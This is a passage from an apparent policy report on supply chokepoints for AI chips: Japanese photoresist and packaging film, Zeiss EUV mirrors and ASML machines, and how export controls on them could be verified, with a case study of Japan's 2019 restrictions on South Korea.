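EUV resists need this amplification because they receive few photons. An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts, 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose of energy contains a fourteenth as many photons. Photons also arrive at random, so a patch that should receive N of them typically gets about √N too many or too few. If a patch should receive 1,400 photons of 193 nm light, the typical error is 37, or less than 3 per cent. The same dose of EUV contains only 100 photons, and the typical error rises to 10 per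 cent, enough to roughen the edges of very fine lines.

Resist makers could reduce this error by making the resist less sensitive, so that it needs more light, but each exposure would then take longer. Stronger amplification also blurs the pattern, because the acid drifts during the bake. Murashige describes this as a trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity.

Each wavelength of light needs its own resist. Fabs name DUV resists after the laser gases, with KrF resist used for 248 nm light and ArF resist for 193 nm light. ArF resist needs a different polymer because the usual KrF polymer absorbs so much 193 nm light that little would reach the bottom of the film. EUV light poses the opposite problem, because ordinary polymers absorb too little of it.

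Metal oxide resists address this with tin, which absorbs EUV light well. The exposed areas link together and harden, and the developer removes the rest. No acid has to travel through the film, so there is less blur. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* gives figures from Inpria, an American resist maker that JSR bought in 2021. Inpria's resist absorbs EUV photons about five times as efficiently as a conventional one, and its molecular building blocks are about a fifth the size. However, any metal left on the wafer can cause defects, and fabs have much more experience with conventional resists.

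The American toolmaker Lam Research has developed a dry photoresist, which its machines deposit from a vapour. Its partners for the ingredients are Entegris and Gelest, both in the United States, although Japan's Mitsubishi Chemical owns Gelest. Dry resist could therefore make some EUV layers less dependent on Japan's resist makers, but a fab would need new equipment and a lot of practice to use it.

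### Why the recipe is hard to copy

Knowing the ingredients of a resist is not enough to make a good one. Murashige reports that the newest chemically amplified resists need a separate reaction vessel for each ingredient to prevent contamination, and that suppliers have to make more varieties in smaller batches. Keeping quality constant over time is also very hard because the polymer and the acid generator don't mix perfectly evenly.

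Resist makers then adjust the mixture with the fab. Tom's Hardware reports that each new generation of chips takes hundreds of test cycles to match the resist to the light dose, the etching chemistry and the other steps. When JSR sent samples to Taiwan from Japan, the United States and Belgium, shipping alone added weeks to each cycle.

A newcomer needs access to the right lithography machine as well as a cooperative customer. In 2023 even the Japanese companies had to fly their EUV resists abroad for testing, because an EUV machine costs tens of billions of yen and Japan had none they could use. Murashige puts the whole photoresist market at about 230 billion yen, so one machine would be a large expense for any supplier. A government could easily pay for a resist plant, but it would have more trouble getting the years of testing done.

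### Who makes it

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is the largest photoresist supplier, followed by JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, according to Tom's Hardware. JSR has about a quarter of the world market. Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical also make resist in Japan. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* ranked the American company DuPont a distant fourth.

Published figures for Japan's share of photoresist vary widely, and most have no clear origin. Asia Times attributes two of the most common, 70 per cent of all resist and 95 per cent of EUV resist, to a Beijing columnist who writes as "Diudiu". Taiwan's *Commercial Times* published the same two figures, and TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) then repeated them. TrendForce's *Japan Ramps Up Photoresist Investment for 2nm Chips* (2025) cites a higher figure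 from the newspaper Nikkei, 91 per cent of all resist.

| Market | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All resist, Japanese makers | Over 70% | "Diudiu" and *Commercial Times* |
| All resist, Japanese makers | About 80% | Tom's Hardware, no origin given |
| All resist, Japanese makers | About 91% | Nikkei |
| EUV resist, Japanese makers | 95% | "Diudiu" and *Commercial Times* |
| EUV resist, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu | Nearly 85% | Unnamed industry estimates in Tom's Hardware |
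| "Global market", Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu | About 80% | *Commercial Times* |

The two EUV figures are compatible if other Japanese makers, including Fujifilm, have about a tenth of the market. The last figure can't be right for all resist, because adding JSR's quarter would bring the total to 105 per cent. It may refer to one type of resist, but TrendForce's account of the *Commercial Times* report does not identify which. None of these sources breaks down KrF or ArF resist by company.

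These disagreements hardly matter for the concentration test. Even if Japan's share of all resist is 70 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by country is at least 4,900. For EUV resist, the index by company is at least 2,400 if three firms share 85 per cent of the market equally, and higher if their shares are unequal.

Resist production is spreading outside Japan, but ownership remains Japanese. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu already make resist in Taiwan. After TSMC asked for a plant there, JSR set up a joint venture in April 2026 to build one, which could open in 2028. JSR is also building a metal oxide resist plant in South Korea, which is due to start mass production by the end of 2026. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo plans another South Korean plant for 2030, mainly for packaging resists.

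Taiwan and South Korea can license or stop exports from plants on their territory, so a Japanese embargo would increasingly need their help. Japan would keep some influence because a government-backed fund owns JSR and some ingredients will still come from Japan. The chemical company Adeka, for example, is preparing to make metal compounds for the new resists there.

### Shelf life

Unlike quartz, which buyers can store for years, photoresist expires. *Asia Times* quotes a columnist in Henan who gives a shelf life of 6 to 12 months, while *Commercial Times* gives 3 to 6 months for advanced resists. Neither cites a manufacturer's specification, and shelf life probably varies by product.

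Even the longest of these estimates would limit a stockpile to about a year's use. According to Tom's Hardware, customer qualification takes several years. If qualifying a replacement took two years and stocks lasted six months, a fab would be short of approved resist for 18 months. Output would not necessarily fall to zero, because the fab might use an unapproved resist and accept more defective chips.

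Asia Times and TrendForce both mention a pause in Shin-Etsu's deliveries in 2021 that supposedly cut the "efficiency" of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, by 20 per cent. This possible precedent is weaker than it looks, because the claim in Asia Times comes from another pseudonymous columnist, who does not explain what "efficiency" means.

### China's resist makers

Chinese companies have made the most progress with g-line and i-line resists, which are used in older lithography and named after the mercury-lamp light that exposes them. *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (愛傳媒, 2026) gives recent figures, but they are rough because this Taiwanese commentary relies partly on Chinese social media.

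| Type | Chinese-made share of China's supply | Evidence of use in production |
|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | Over 60% overall, 20–25% for more demanding 300 mm processes | Up from zero in 2015 |
| KrF | Under 5% | Beijing Kehua, Xuzhou B&C and a third maker have long-term contracts with several fabs |
| ArF | Under 5% | Xuzhou B&C claimed a breakthrough for 14 nm chips in 2024, with mass production planned within five years |
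| EUV | Under 5% | None reported; a national testing standard dates from October 2025 |

The KrF figure may be out of date, since TrendForce cites an almost identical one for all high-end resists in 2022. The KrF figure also seems low if three companies now have contracts worth hundreds of millions of yuan. For ArF, Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers' share is still negligible and that analysts consider Xuzhou B&C's timetable optimistic. EUV resist is even harder for China because its resist makers have no commercial EUV machines to test on and no domestic customers.

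TrendForce also reports that China aims to make 40 per cent of the resist it uses in 2026, up from about 10 per cent in 2024. This target traces back to the columnist who described SMIC's loss of efficiency. China might reach it across all types of resist, since older types count towards the total, but that would not show that China could replace Japanese ArF resist.

ArF resist is the most important type for Chinese AI chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its 7-nanometre chips with repeated ArF exposures, each of which needs another coat of resist.

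### Did Japan stop shipments in 2025?

Around 18 November 2025, claims spread across Chinese social media that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had suspended resist shipments. Relations between China and Japan had just worsened because Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Asia Times reported that the claims were unverified and that they named the wrong companies. Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, and Mitsubishi Chemical makes a raw material for resist.

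Asia Times suspected that stock speculators had started the rumour. Between 19 and 24 November, shares in Beijing Kehua's parent company rose 14 per cent, and those in Anhui Guofeng, another company that investors associated with photoresist, rose more than 46 per cent. Shareholders benefited from the rumour, but this does not establish who started it.

The story became more definite as outlets repeated it. On 1 December, Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* cited Asia Times as saying that shipments had been completely suspended, and treated the naming of Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical as a sign that the report was true. Two days later, TrendForce relayed a more plausible *Commercial Times* report that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese fabs. TrendForce added that the rumour might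 have begun when Shin-Etsu, short of KrF capacity, limited sales to smaller customers. Japan's government had not announced a ban.

According to a second rumour in June 2026, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, which do make photoresist, were refusing new Chinese orders and withdrawing their technical staff. 愛傳媒 found only social media posts behind it. It also checked China's customs records, which showed that 21,100 tonnes of resist arrived from Japan between January and May 2026, slightly more than in the same months of 2025.

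That is good evidence against a complete halt, but the tonnage is puzzling. It works out to about 51,000 tonnes a year, three times the 16,000 tonnes Murashige gives for Japan's annual exports to China. Trade may have grown since 2023, but Murashige's figure covers a broader customs category, so it should be the larger of the two. The comparison with the previous year is more useful, provided both years' figures cover the same category.

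A partial cut might not show in the customs total. Advanced resists sell in small volumes, so ArF shipments could collapse while the total kept rising. 愛傳媒 argues that this happened, with almost no new ArF orders in those five months. But customs records count deliveries, not orders, and the customs code 愛傳媒 used covers every type of resist. The article also reports that in November 2025 Japan began reviewing exports of ArF and EUV resist case by case, with a wait of up to 90 days. It cites no Japanese government document for that claim, and says elsewhere that Japan has not explicitly banned resist exports.

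Japan almost certainly did not stop all shipments. Delays or informal limits on ArF resist are possible, and they would be hard to detect from outside unless customs authorities gave each type of resist its own code.

### Proposals to restrict resist exports

Shortly after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to limit sales of lithography machines, SemiAnalysis argued for stopping photoresist shipments to China too, as Khan had suggested in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. SMIC alone already had more than a hundred DUV machines. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could rearrange them to process well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, and foreign governments could not tell which chips the machines were printing.

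The same ignorance makes a precise embargo difficult, because an exporter can't be sure of stopping AI chips without also stopping chips for cars and phones. An embargo on EUV resist would affect few other products, but it would achieve little while China has no EUV machines to use the resist in.

Murashige objects on commercial grounds that Japanese companies would lose a very large market and Chinese ones would gain a reason to build their own supply chain. He prefers that Japanese companies keep selling the middle grades while protecting the most advanced technology. But he counts ArF as a middle grade and also worries that larger exports could leak know-how, so his advice does not settle what to do about ArF, the hardest case.

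China could retaliate too. In September 2026 it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to lay down silicon films, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). China called this an anti-dumping measure. Shin-Etsu, one of China's main resist suppliers, was among the companies affected.

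### Ajinomoto's packaging film

Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) is the usual insulation between the copper layers of the substrate under an AI chip. Substrate makers laminate a sheet of it onto the board, add fine wiring and repeat. Ajinomoto introduced the film in 1999 for personal computer processors.

Nearly every source puts Ajinomoto's share above 95 per cent, but the figure seems to come from the company itself. QYResearch's *ABF(味之素增材膜)* presents it as Ajinomoto's claim about insulating film for high-performance chips, and Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) repeats it from a company presentation. A share of "ABF" alone would mean little, since ABF is Ajinomoto's brand. A 95 per cent share gives a concentration index of at least 9,025, and the market would be extremely concentrated even if the company had greatly exaggerated its share.

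AI chips need far more film than older processors. *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips* (Song, 2026) cites an estimate that a standard panel yields 270 substrates of 830 square millimetres each, but only 20 of 10,000 square millimetres. Large substrates also have more layers. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies have been reserving substrate capacity through 2028.

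In August 2026 Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their supply of ABF chip packaging film by 30 per cent. *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) noted that the reported cut followed Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports and that China made less than 5 per cent of the film it needed. *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film* (Li, 2026) called the film the latest "pressure point" in China's drive for self-reliance.

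The cut may have had a commercial motive. A week later Song reported that Ajinomoto's lines were practically full and that the company was prioritizing film for AI chips and other demanding products. If Chinese customers mostly bought simpler grades, that policy alone could have reduced their share. But Ajinomoto had said in June that it could meet demand through 2030, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. It could also raise output by adding shifts, according to Quartr's summary from September. A shortage therefore doesn't fully explain the cut, though new shifts take time to staff.

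A 30 per cent cut in the film supply might not reduce China's output of AI chips at all, because its substrate makers could reserve the remaining film for AI processors and leave makers of ordinary computers short. A complete cut-off would be much more serious.

The most credible replacement, a similar film from Sekisui Chemical, is also Japanese. It works on existing production lines, and QYResearch reports Sekisui's claim that major substrate makers in Japan and Taiwan have adopted it. GII's *ABF(Ajinomoto Build-up Film)全球市場* lists the Chinese companies Wuhan Sanxuan and Shenzhen EPS among the producers, but estimates that Japan makes about 99 per cent of the film. James describes Chinese substitutes as still racing to qualify. Ajinomoto tailors its film to each customer, so a rival has to match several versions of it.

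Ajinomoto is expanding slowly. It opened a plant in Gunma in 2025, and TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that the next one, in Gifu, will start operating in 2032. Ajinomoto will then have three production sites, all in Japan.

### How resist and film do on the three tests

Japanese companies control most of the supply of both photoresist and packaging film. Japan's government could stop most film exports on its own, but it would increasingly need Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate to do the same for resist.

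Advanced resist is harder to replace quickly than quartz or the process gases, because it expires within months and a substitute takes years to qualify. An embargo on ArF resist could seriously disrupt Chinese production of AI chips, though the effect would weaken as Chinese suppliers gained experience. I-line resist already offers little leverage. Packaging film is also hard to replace quickly, but China may find a substitute for it easier to develop than one for advanced resist, because the work doesn't require a restricted lithography machine.

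Resist sales are more informative than gas sales. A fab that regularly buys EUV resist almost certainly has an EUV machine, and a supplier that has spent months adjusting a resist knows roughly which generation of chips it is for. This information would help an inspector distinguish an advanced fab from an old one, but not AI processors from phone processors of the same generation. The fab also washes the resist off the wafers during production, so it does not remain as evidence.

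Packaging film is better suited to monitoring than photoresist. It comes from very few plants and stays in the finished package, and an AI chip needs an unusually large area of it. An inspector could compare film deliveries with the number and size of the substrates a factory ships. Server and networking chips also use the film, so the inspector would need to see which chips the factory mounted on those substrates.

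## EUV mirrors and other lithography optics

EUV light bounces off about ten mirrors, all from the German company Zeiss, before it reaches the photoresist. Each mirror stays in one machine for a long time, so inspectors could in principle count the mirrors much as they count fuel assemblies at a nuclear plant.

### Why EUV light needs mirrors

Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so EUV machines have to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum chamber instead of lenses (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). To produce the light, lasers hit 50,000 tin droplets a second, each 30 micrometres across, and turn them into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

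An EUV mirror has 40 to 50 pairs of very thin molybdenum and silicon layers on a glass base, because an ordinary metal mirror reflects almost none of the EUV light that hits it head-on. Each boundary between the two materials reflects less than 1 per cent of the light. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, so light reflected from one pair travels about 14 nm further than light reflected from the pair above it. That is close to one wavelength, so the reflected waves line up and reinforce each other. Together the layers reflect about 70 per cent of the light.

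These losses multiply. On the way to the wafer the light reflects about eleven times, including once off the mask, which is also a mirror. The fraction that arrives is

0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or 2 per cent. Slightly worse mirrors would make a large difference. At 65 per cent per reflection, less than 1 per cent of the light would arrive, and the machine would need more than twice as much source power to work at the same speed.

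The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. A bump of height h changes the length of the light's path by 2h, because the light covers that distance on the way in and again on the way out. A common rule in optics is that an image stays sharp if the average path error is below about a fourteenth of the wavelength, which for EUV is 0.96 nm. The six mirrors that project the pattern onto the wafer share this allowance. If their errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so

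2h × √6 ≤ 0.96 nm, which gives h ≤ 0.2 nm

This is about the width of a silicon atom. The same rule would allow 2.8 nm for 193 nm light. Chipmakers need better than a merely sharp image, so the real tolerance is tighter.

Heat makes this accuracy hard to maintain, because each mirror absorbs the light it does not reflect and warms up. If one spot on a slab of window glass 3 cm thick became a hundredth of a degree warmer than the rest, it would swell by about 2.5 nm, more than ten times the tolerance. The mirrors therefore need a base of glass that hardly expands. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, notes that even a thousandth of a degree can matter in work this precise.

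### Who makes the parts

An EUV machine contains about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML itself reportedly makes only 15 per cent of the machine. Most of those suppliers probably have competitors, but the makers of the main optical parts have few or none.

| Part | Known makers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | 1 |
| Laser that hits the tin | Trumpf (Germany) | 1 |
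| Rest of the light source | Cymer (United States, owned by ASML) | 1 |
| Low-expansion glass | Corning (United States), Schott (Germany) | At least 2 |
| Mask blanks | AGC and Hoya (both Japan) | 2 |
| Complete machine | ASML (Netherlands) | 1 |

VerWey's own list makes the supply look slightly more diverse. It has two companies under lasers, Trumpf and Cymer, but a buyer could not replace one with the other, because Cymer builds its light source around Trumpf's laser. It also lists Berliner Glas, another ASML subsidiary, under mirrors, but longform.social, a blog that analysed ASML's annual report, describes Zeiss as the only supplier of ASML's lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors.

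Mask blanks are the only item in the table that fabs need to keep buying. A blank is a plate of low-expansion glass with the same kind of reflective layers as a mirror. A mask maker adds the pattern for one layer of one chip design, so an inspector could tell from a finished mask what a fab is printing, but not from a mirror, which reflects every pattern equally well.

ASML recorded sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, compared with 279 DUV machines in 2025. These figures can lag deliveries because some customers receive a machine before final testing, and ASML records the sale only after they formally accept it, according to its *Strategic report*. An inspector would therefore need a list of individual machines as well as the sales figures.

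### Why machines and mirrors are easier to track than chemicals

ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that have left service. At ten mirrors each, these 340 machines account for roughly 3,400 mirrors, plus spares. By comparison, international trade in photoresist amounts to thousands of tonnes.

The machines are also hard to move secretly. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in 40 containers, carried by 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A single mirror is much easier to hide but of little use without the rest of the set.

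EUV mirrors, unlike neon atoms, can be told apart because no two have exactly the same surface errors. Zeiss has to measure those errors to correct them, so its records could in principle identify a mirror even if someone had removed the serial number.

Owners also depend on ASML to keep their machines running. Its engineers visit often with spare parts and can check that a machine is where it should be. ASML reports that it reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned by customers and its own factory. A monitoring scheme could build on this by requiring the owner to return each old mirror before receiving a new one.

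Tracking has worked less well for older optics. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the first advanced DUV machine made in China uses Zeiss projection lenses. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, co-developed the machine, and SMIC and Huawei are testing it. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both accounts are right, the lenses probably came from ASML machines, and second-hand DUV machines are an obvious source. A register of complete machines would not have shown where a lens went after someone took the machine apart.

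### The June 2026 dispute over a missing machine

In the spring of 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, under American pressure. On 19 June Bloomberg reported the meetings, and *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises the accusation and ASML's denial.

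Anonymous American officials accused ASML of not acting in good faith, citing exports to China of equipment connected with EUV machines. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, in Tom's Hardware, says this equipment included systems for transporting the machines. The officials declined to show any evidence, saying it was sensitive, and did not claim to have proof of a complete machine in China. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's questions about whether it had such proof.

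ASML responded that it had never sent China a complete EUV machine, nor any parts or other equipment "specially designed" for one. Given this wording, the two sides could both be partly right. If ASML uses some transport equipment for both DUV and EUV machines, it could have legally exported that equipment with a DUV order, and an American official could still have regarded it as EUV equipment. Neither side has given enough detail to test this explanation.

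After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML prepared a document for officials in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), the document lists 314 machines in use and 26 out of service, none of them in China. In it, ASML also says that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. The Dutch foreign ministry responded that the Netherlands enforces its restrictions "very strictly", according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026).

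ASML's account is more convincing. The company gave specific figures that someone could check, while the officials gave no serial number or location. A machine of this size would also be hard to install and run without ASML's engineers. But ASML has a strong commercial interest in the answer, and it cited only its own records.

The dispute appears to have faded without a resolution. By 24 June the argument had moved to an American bill that would further restrict ASML's exports. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left talks in Washington mainly irritated by the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The accusation may have been a way to pressure ASML, but Gore-Langton notes it is unclear why the issue resurfaced or what Washington wanted.

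### What an inspector would have needed

An outside inspector could have largely settled whether China had a complete EUV machine without going there. If ASML has built 340 machines and the inspector finds all 340 elsewhere, none of them can be in China.

The inspector would first need to know that 340 is the right number. Zeiss supplies a set of mirrors for every machine and Trumpf supplies a laser, so the inspector could check ASML's delivery records against theirs. All three companies would have to falsify their records consistently to hide a machine. Spare parts would complicate the comparison, though probably not enough to hide a complete set of optics.

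The next step would be to visit the machines. The IAEA's sampling formula shows how many visits this would take. With 340 machines and only one missing, a 90 per cent chance of discovering the gap requires checking

340 × (1 − 0.1) = 306 machines

Random sampling therefore saves little work when a single missing item matters. But a few large chipmakers own nearly all the machines and keep many of them at the same sites, so a team could plausibly visit every machine.

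The 26 machines out of service deserve the closest attention. ASML's automatic alerts would reveal that a working machine had stopped sending signals, but nobody expects signals from a retired one. An inspector would want to see what remains of each retired machine and records of where its mirrors went. The inspector would also want to ask about a machine that, according to Tom's Hardware, SMIC bought but that remains in the Netherlands. ASML has told Reuters that it never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The sale was probably never completed, but the inspector should still see the machine.

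The accusation about EUV equipment would be harder to resolve. An inspector would need the officials to identify the equipment, and would then need ASML's export declarations and access to the Chinese buyer. Intelligence agencies give the IAEA information in confidence, but the United States could not do the same here because no equivalent body exists for chipmaking machines.

### China's own EUV machine

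Even a complete register of ASML's machines would leave out one that China built. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip.

Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the prototype, and Reuters' sources considered their knowledge essential. Pakistan's centrifuge programme also started with knowledge that an employee took from a European supplier. Counting mirrors or machines would not have revealed the ASML engineers' transfer of knowledge.

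The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought second-hand components, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Two of the sources said it also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The optics were the main weakness. Researchers struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's systems, although a Chinese institute in Changchun had developed optics good enough for testing. This is fairly strong evidence that the controls work best on EUV mirrors, since no Chinese customer has ever been able to buy a complete machine containing them.

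Since then, most progress has been on the light source. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reported in August that the Shenzhen prototype had still not exposed a wafer. In October the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a light source with a claimed 90 per cent of its parts from China (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). That month Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

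| Light source | EUV power |
|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, prototype | 15 W |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, research group | About 100 W |
| ASML, in production machines | About 600 W |
| ASML, demonstrated in 2025 | 1,000 W |

Langdao Silex's source is a fortieth as powerful as ASML's production sources. With ASML's mirrors, less than half a watt of its light would reach the wafer, and Chinese mirrors would probably reflect less. The Harbin result shows that Chinese researchers can do better, but a fab also needs a source that runs reliably for months.

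The Chinese government aims to make working chips with its EUV prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within the next decade. These forecasts may not conflict, because a laboratory can make a few working chips long before a factory can rely on the machine. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips followed only in 2019. China should need less time, since it knows that the method works and has people who have done this work before. If it took half as long as ASML, it would reach commercial production around 2034.

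### Making advanced chips without EUV

Chinese fabs already make advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light. The need for this follows from a formula for the narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

Here NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 for a pattern of evenly spaced lines. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and a limit of about 10 nm. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are roughly 20 nm wide, despite the name, so a single DUV exposure cannot print them.

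One solution is to split the pattern in two. The fab prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Another method needs only one exposure for the lines. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, deposits a thin film on their sides, and removes the ridges, which leaves two narrow lines in place of each ridge. Repeating the procedure gives four. The fab then needs more exposures to cut the lines into useful shapes.

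At the 7-nanometre generation, these methods need up to 25 more patterning steps than EUV. If each of 25 extra steps ruined 0.5 per cent of the chips, the fab would lose about 12 per cent of its output, rising to 22 per cent if each step ruined 1 per cent. These loss rates are illustrative because SMIC does not publish its yields.

Repeated exposures also take up machine time. ASML's best immersion DUV machine handles 330 wafers an hour and its main EUV machine 230. If a layer needs four DUV exposures but only one EUV exposure, a fab needs nearly three DUV machines to replace one EUV machine on that layer. Each exposure must also line up with the previous one. ASML's best immersion machines align layers to within 2.5 nm, an eighth of the width of a 20 nm line.

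SMIC's output shows that the approach works at least for phone processors. The company makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 with its newest process, N+3, on immersion machines from ASML. But the sale of a phone chip reveals little about what it costs to make, particularly when the buyer and the government both want domestic production to succeed.

AI processors are harder to make than phone chips because they are larger, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If 70 per cent of 100-square-millimetre chips are free of defects, and defects fall at random, the share for an 800-square-millimetre AI processor is 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent. Designers can reduce the loss by switching off faulty sections or joining several smaller dies. Still, evidence from phone chips probably overstates how well DUV can replace EUV for AI processors.

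China's advanced output also depends on foreign DUV machines. In 2026 it started low-volume production of its own immersion machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial deployment. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese machines can reach 7 nm with repeated exposures, and in theory 5 nm. Delayed imports of Japanese components have held back production, and nobody has published the machines' speed or alignment accuracy.

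The MATCH Act, the American bill that irritated the Dutch minister, would exploit this dependence. It would ban sales of immersion machines to five leading Chinese chip companies and stop suppliers from servicing the machines those companies already have. It had not become law as of August. A service ban would reduce output gradually, because Chinese fabs have been preparing to maintain older ASML machines with independent engineers and grey-market parts.

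### Verdict on lithography optics

Lithography optics are the most concentrated of the inputs considered so far. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 for both EUV mirrors and complete EUV machines, and above 9,700 for immersion DUV machines, where ASML has an estimated 98.7 per cent of the market. The Dutch and German governments could stop the supply of new EUV machines by acting against one company each.

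EUV mirrors currently have no substitute, and China will probably need years to make its own at the required quality. However, repeated DUV exposure can replace EUV lithography, at least down to 7 nm. Denying China EUV machines has therefore made its AI chips more expensive and limited how many it can make, but has not stopped production. Banning DUV machines and servicing would restrict production further, but it would also affect chips for cars and household goods.

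Complete EUV machines are easier to verify than any of the materials. Inspectors could count them all, check the total against other suppliers' records and notice if one disappeared. Loose optics are harder to track, especially those from the much larger stock of old DUV machines, and a machine that China built in secret would be as difficult to find as an undeclared enrichment plant. Even if inspectors found every EUV machine, they would not know which chips each one prints. To learn that, they would need access to the masks or to the machine's operating records, which could show how many hours it spent on each batch.

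## Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three materials that South Korean companies use to make chips and screens: hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and photoresist for EUV lithography. Japan provided about 70 per cent or more of the world's supply of them, according to the Taipei Times. South Korea has two of the largest memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. This disruption was deliberate, unlike the neon and helium shortages, and economists have since used monthly customs records to measure its effects.

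Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers. It dissolves silicon dioxide, a common insulator in chips, but barely attacks the silicon underneath:

SiO₂ + 6HF → H₂SiF₆ + 2H₂O

Hydrogen fluoride is a simple compound, but it is hard to make pure enough for chipmaking. Fluorinated polyimide is used mainly in flexible screens, so it matters little for AI chips.

### Individual licences and the white list

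Until July 2019, a Japanese exporter could send many shipments of these materials to South Korea under one bulk licence. From 4 July, it needed a separate licence for each contract and had to give Japan's trade ministry (METI) the product's specifications and say who would use it. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on these rules, points out in its *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* that the change applied only to grades already on Japan's list of sensitive goods.

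Japan then removed South Korea from its "white list" of 27 trusted buyers, effective 28 August, according to CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019). This allowed METI to demand a licence for unlisted goods if it suspected misuse, but METI never used this wider power. Haggard and Kim's *Disrupting Supply Chains* cites Korean estimates that the listed and unlisted goods together made up about half of South Korea's imports from Japan.

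METI said that South Korea had "significantly harmed" the trust on which export controls depend, BSS reported. METI also cited "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. The South Korean government saw the measures as retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which the country's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan insisted that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims.

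The security concern had some basis, because hydrogen fluoride can help make both nerve agents and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. But outsiders had little evidence to check. Even CISTEC, which defended the measures, could offer only a list of "possible incidents" that might have prompted them. The timing suggests that the court rulings were at least part of the motive.

South Korea took Japan off its own list of trusted partners, announced that it would end a military intelligence agreement, and complained to the World Trade Organization. The two countries' leaders agreed to restore normal trade in March 2023, and Japan put South Korea back on its white list that July.

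### Licence delays and shipments

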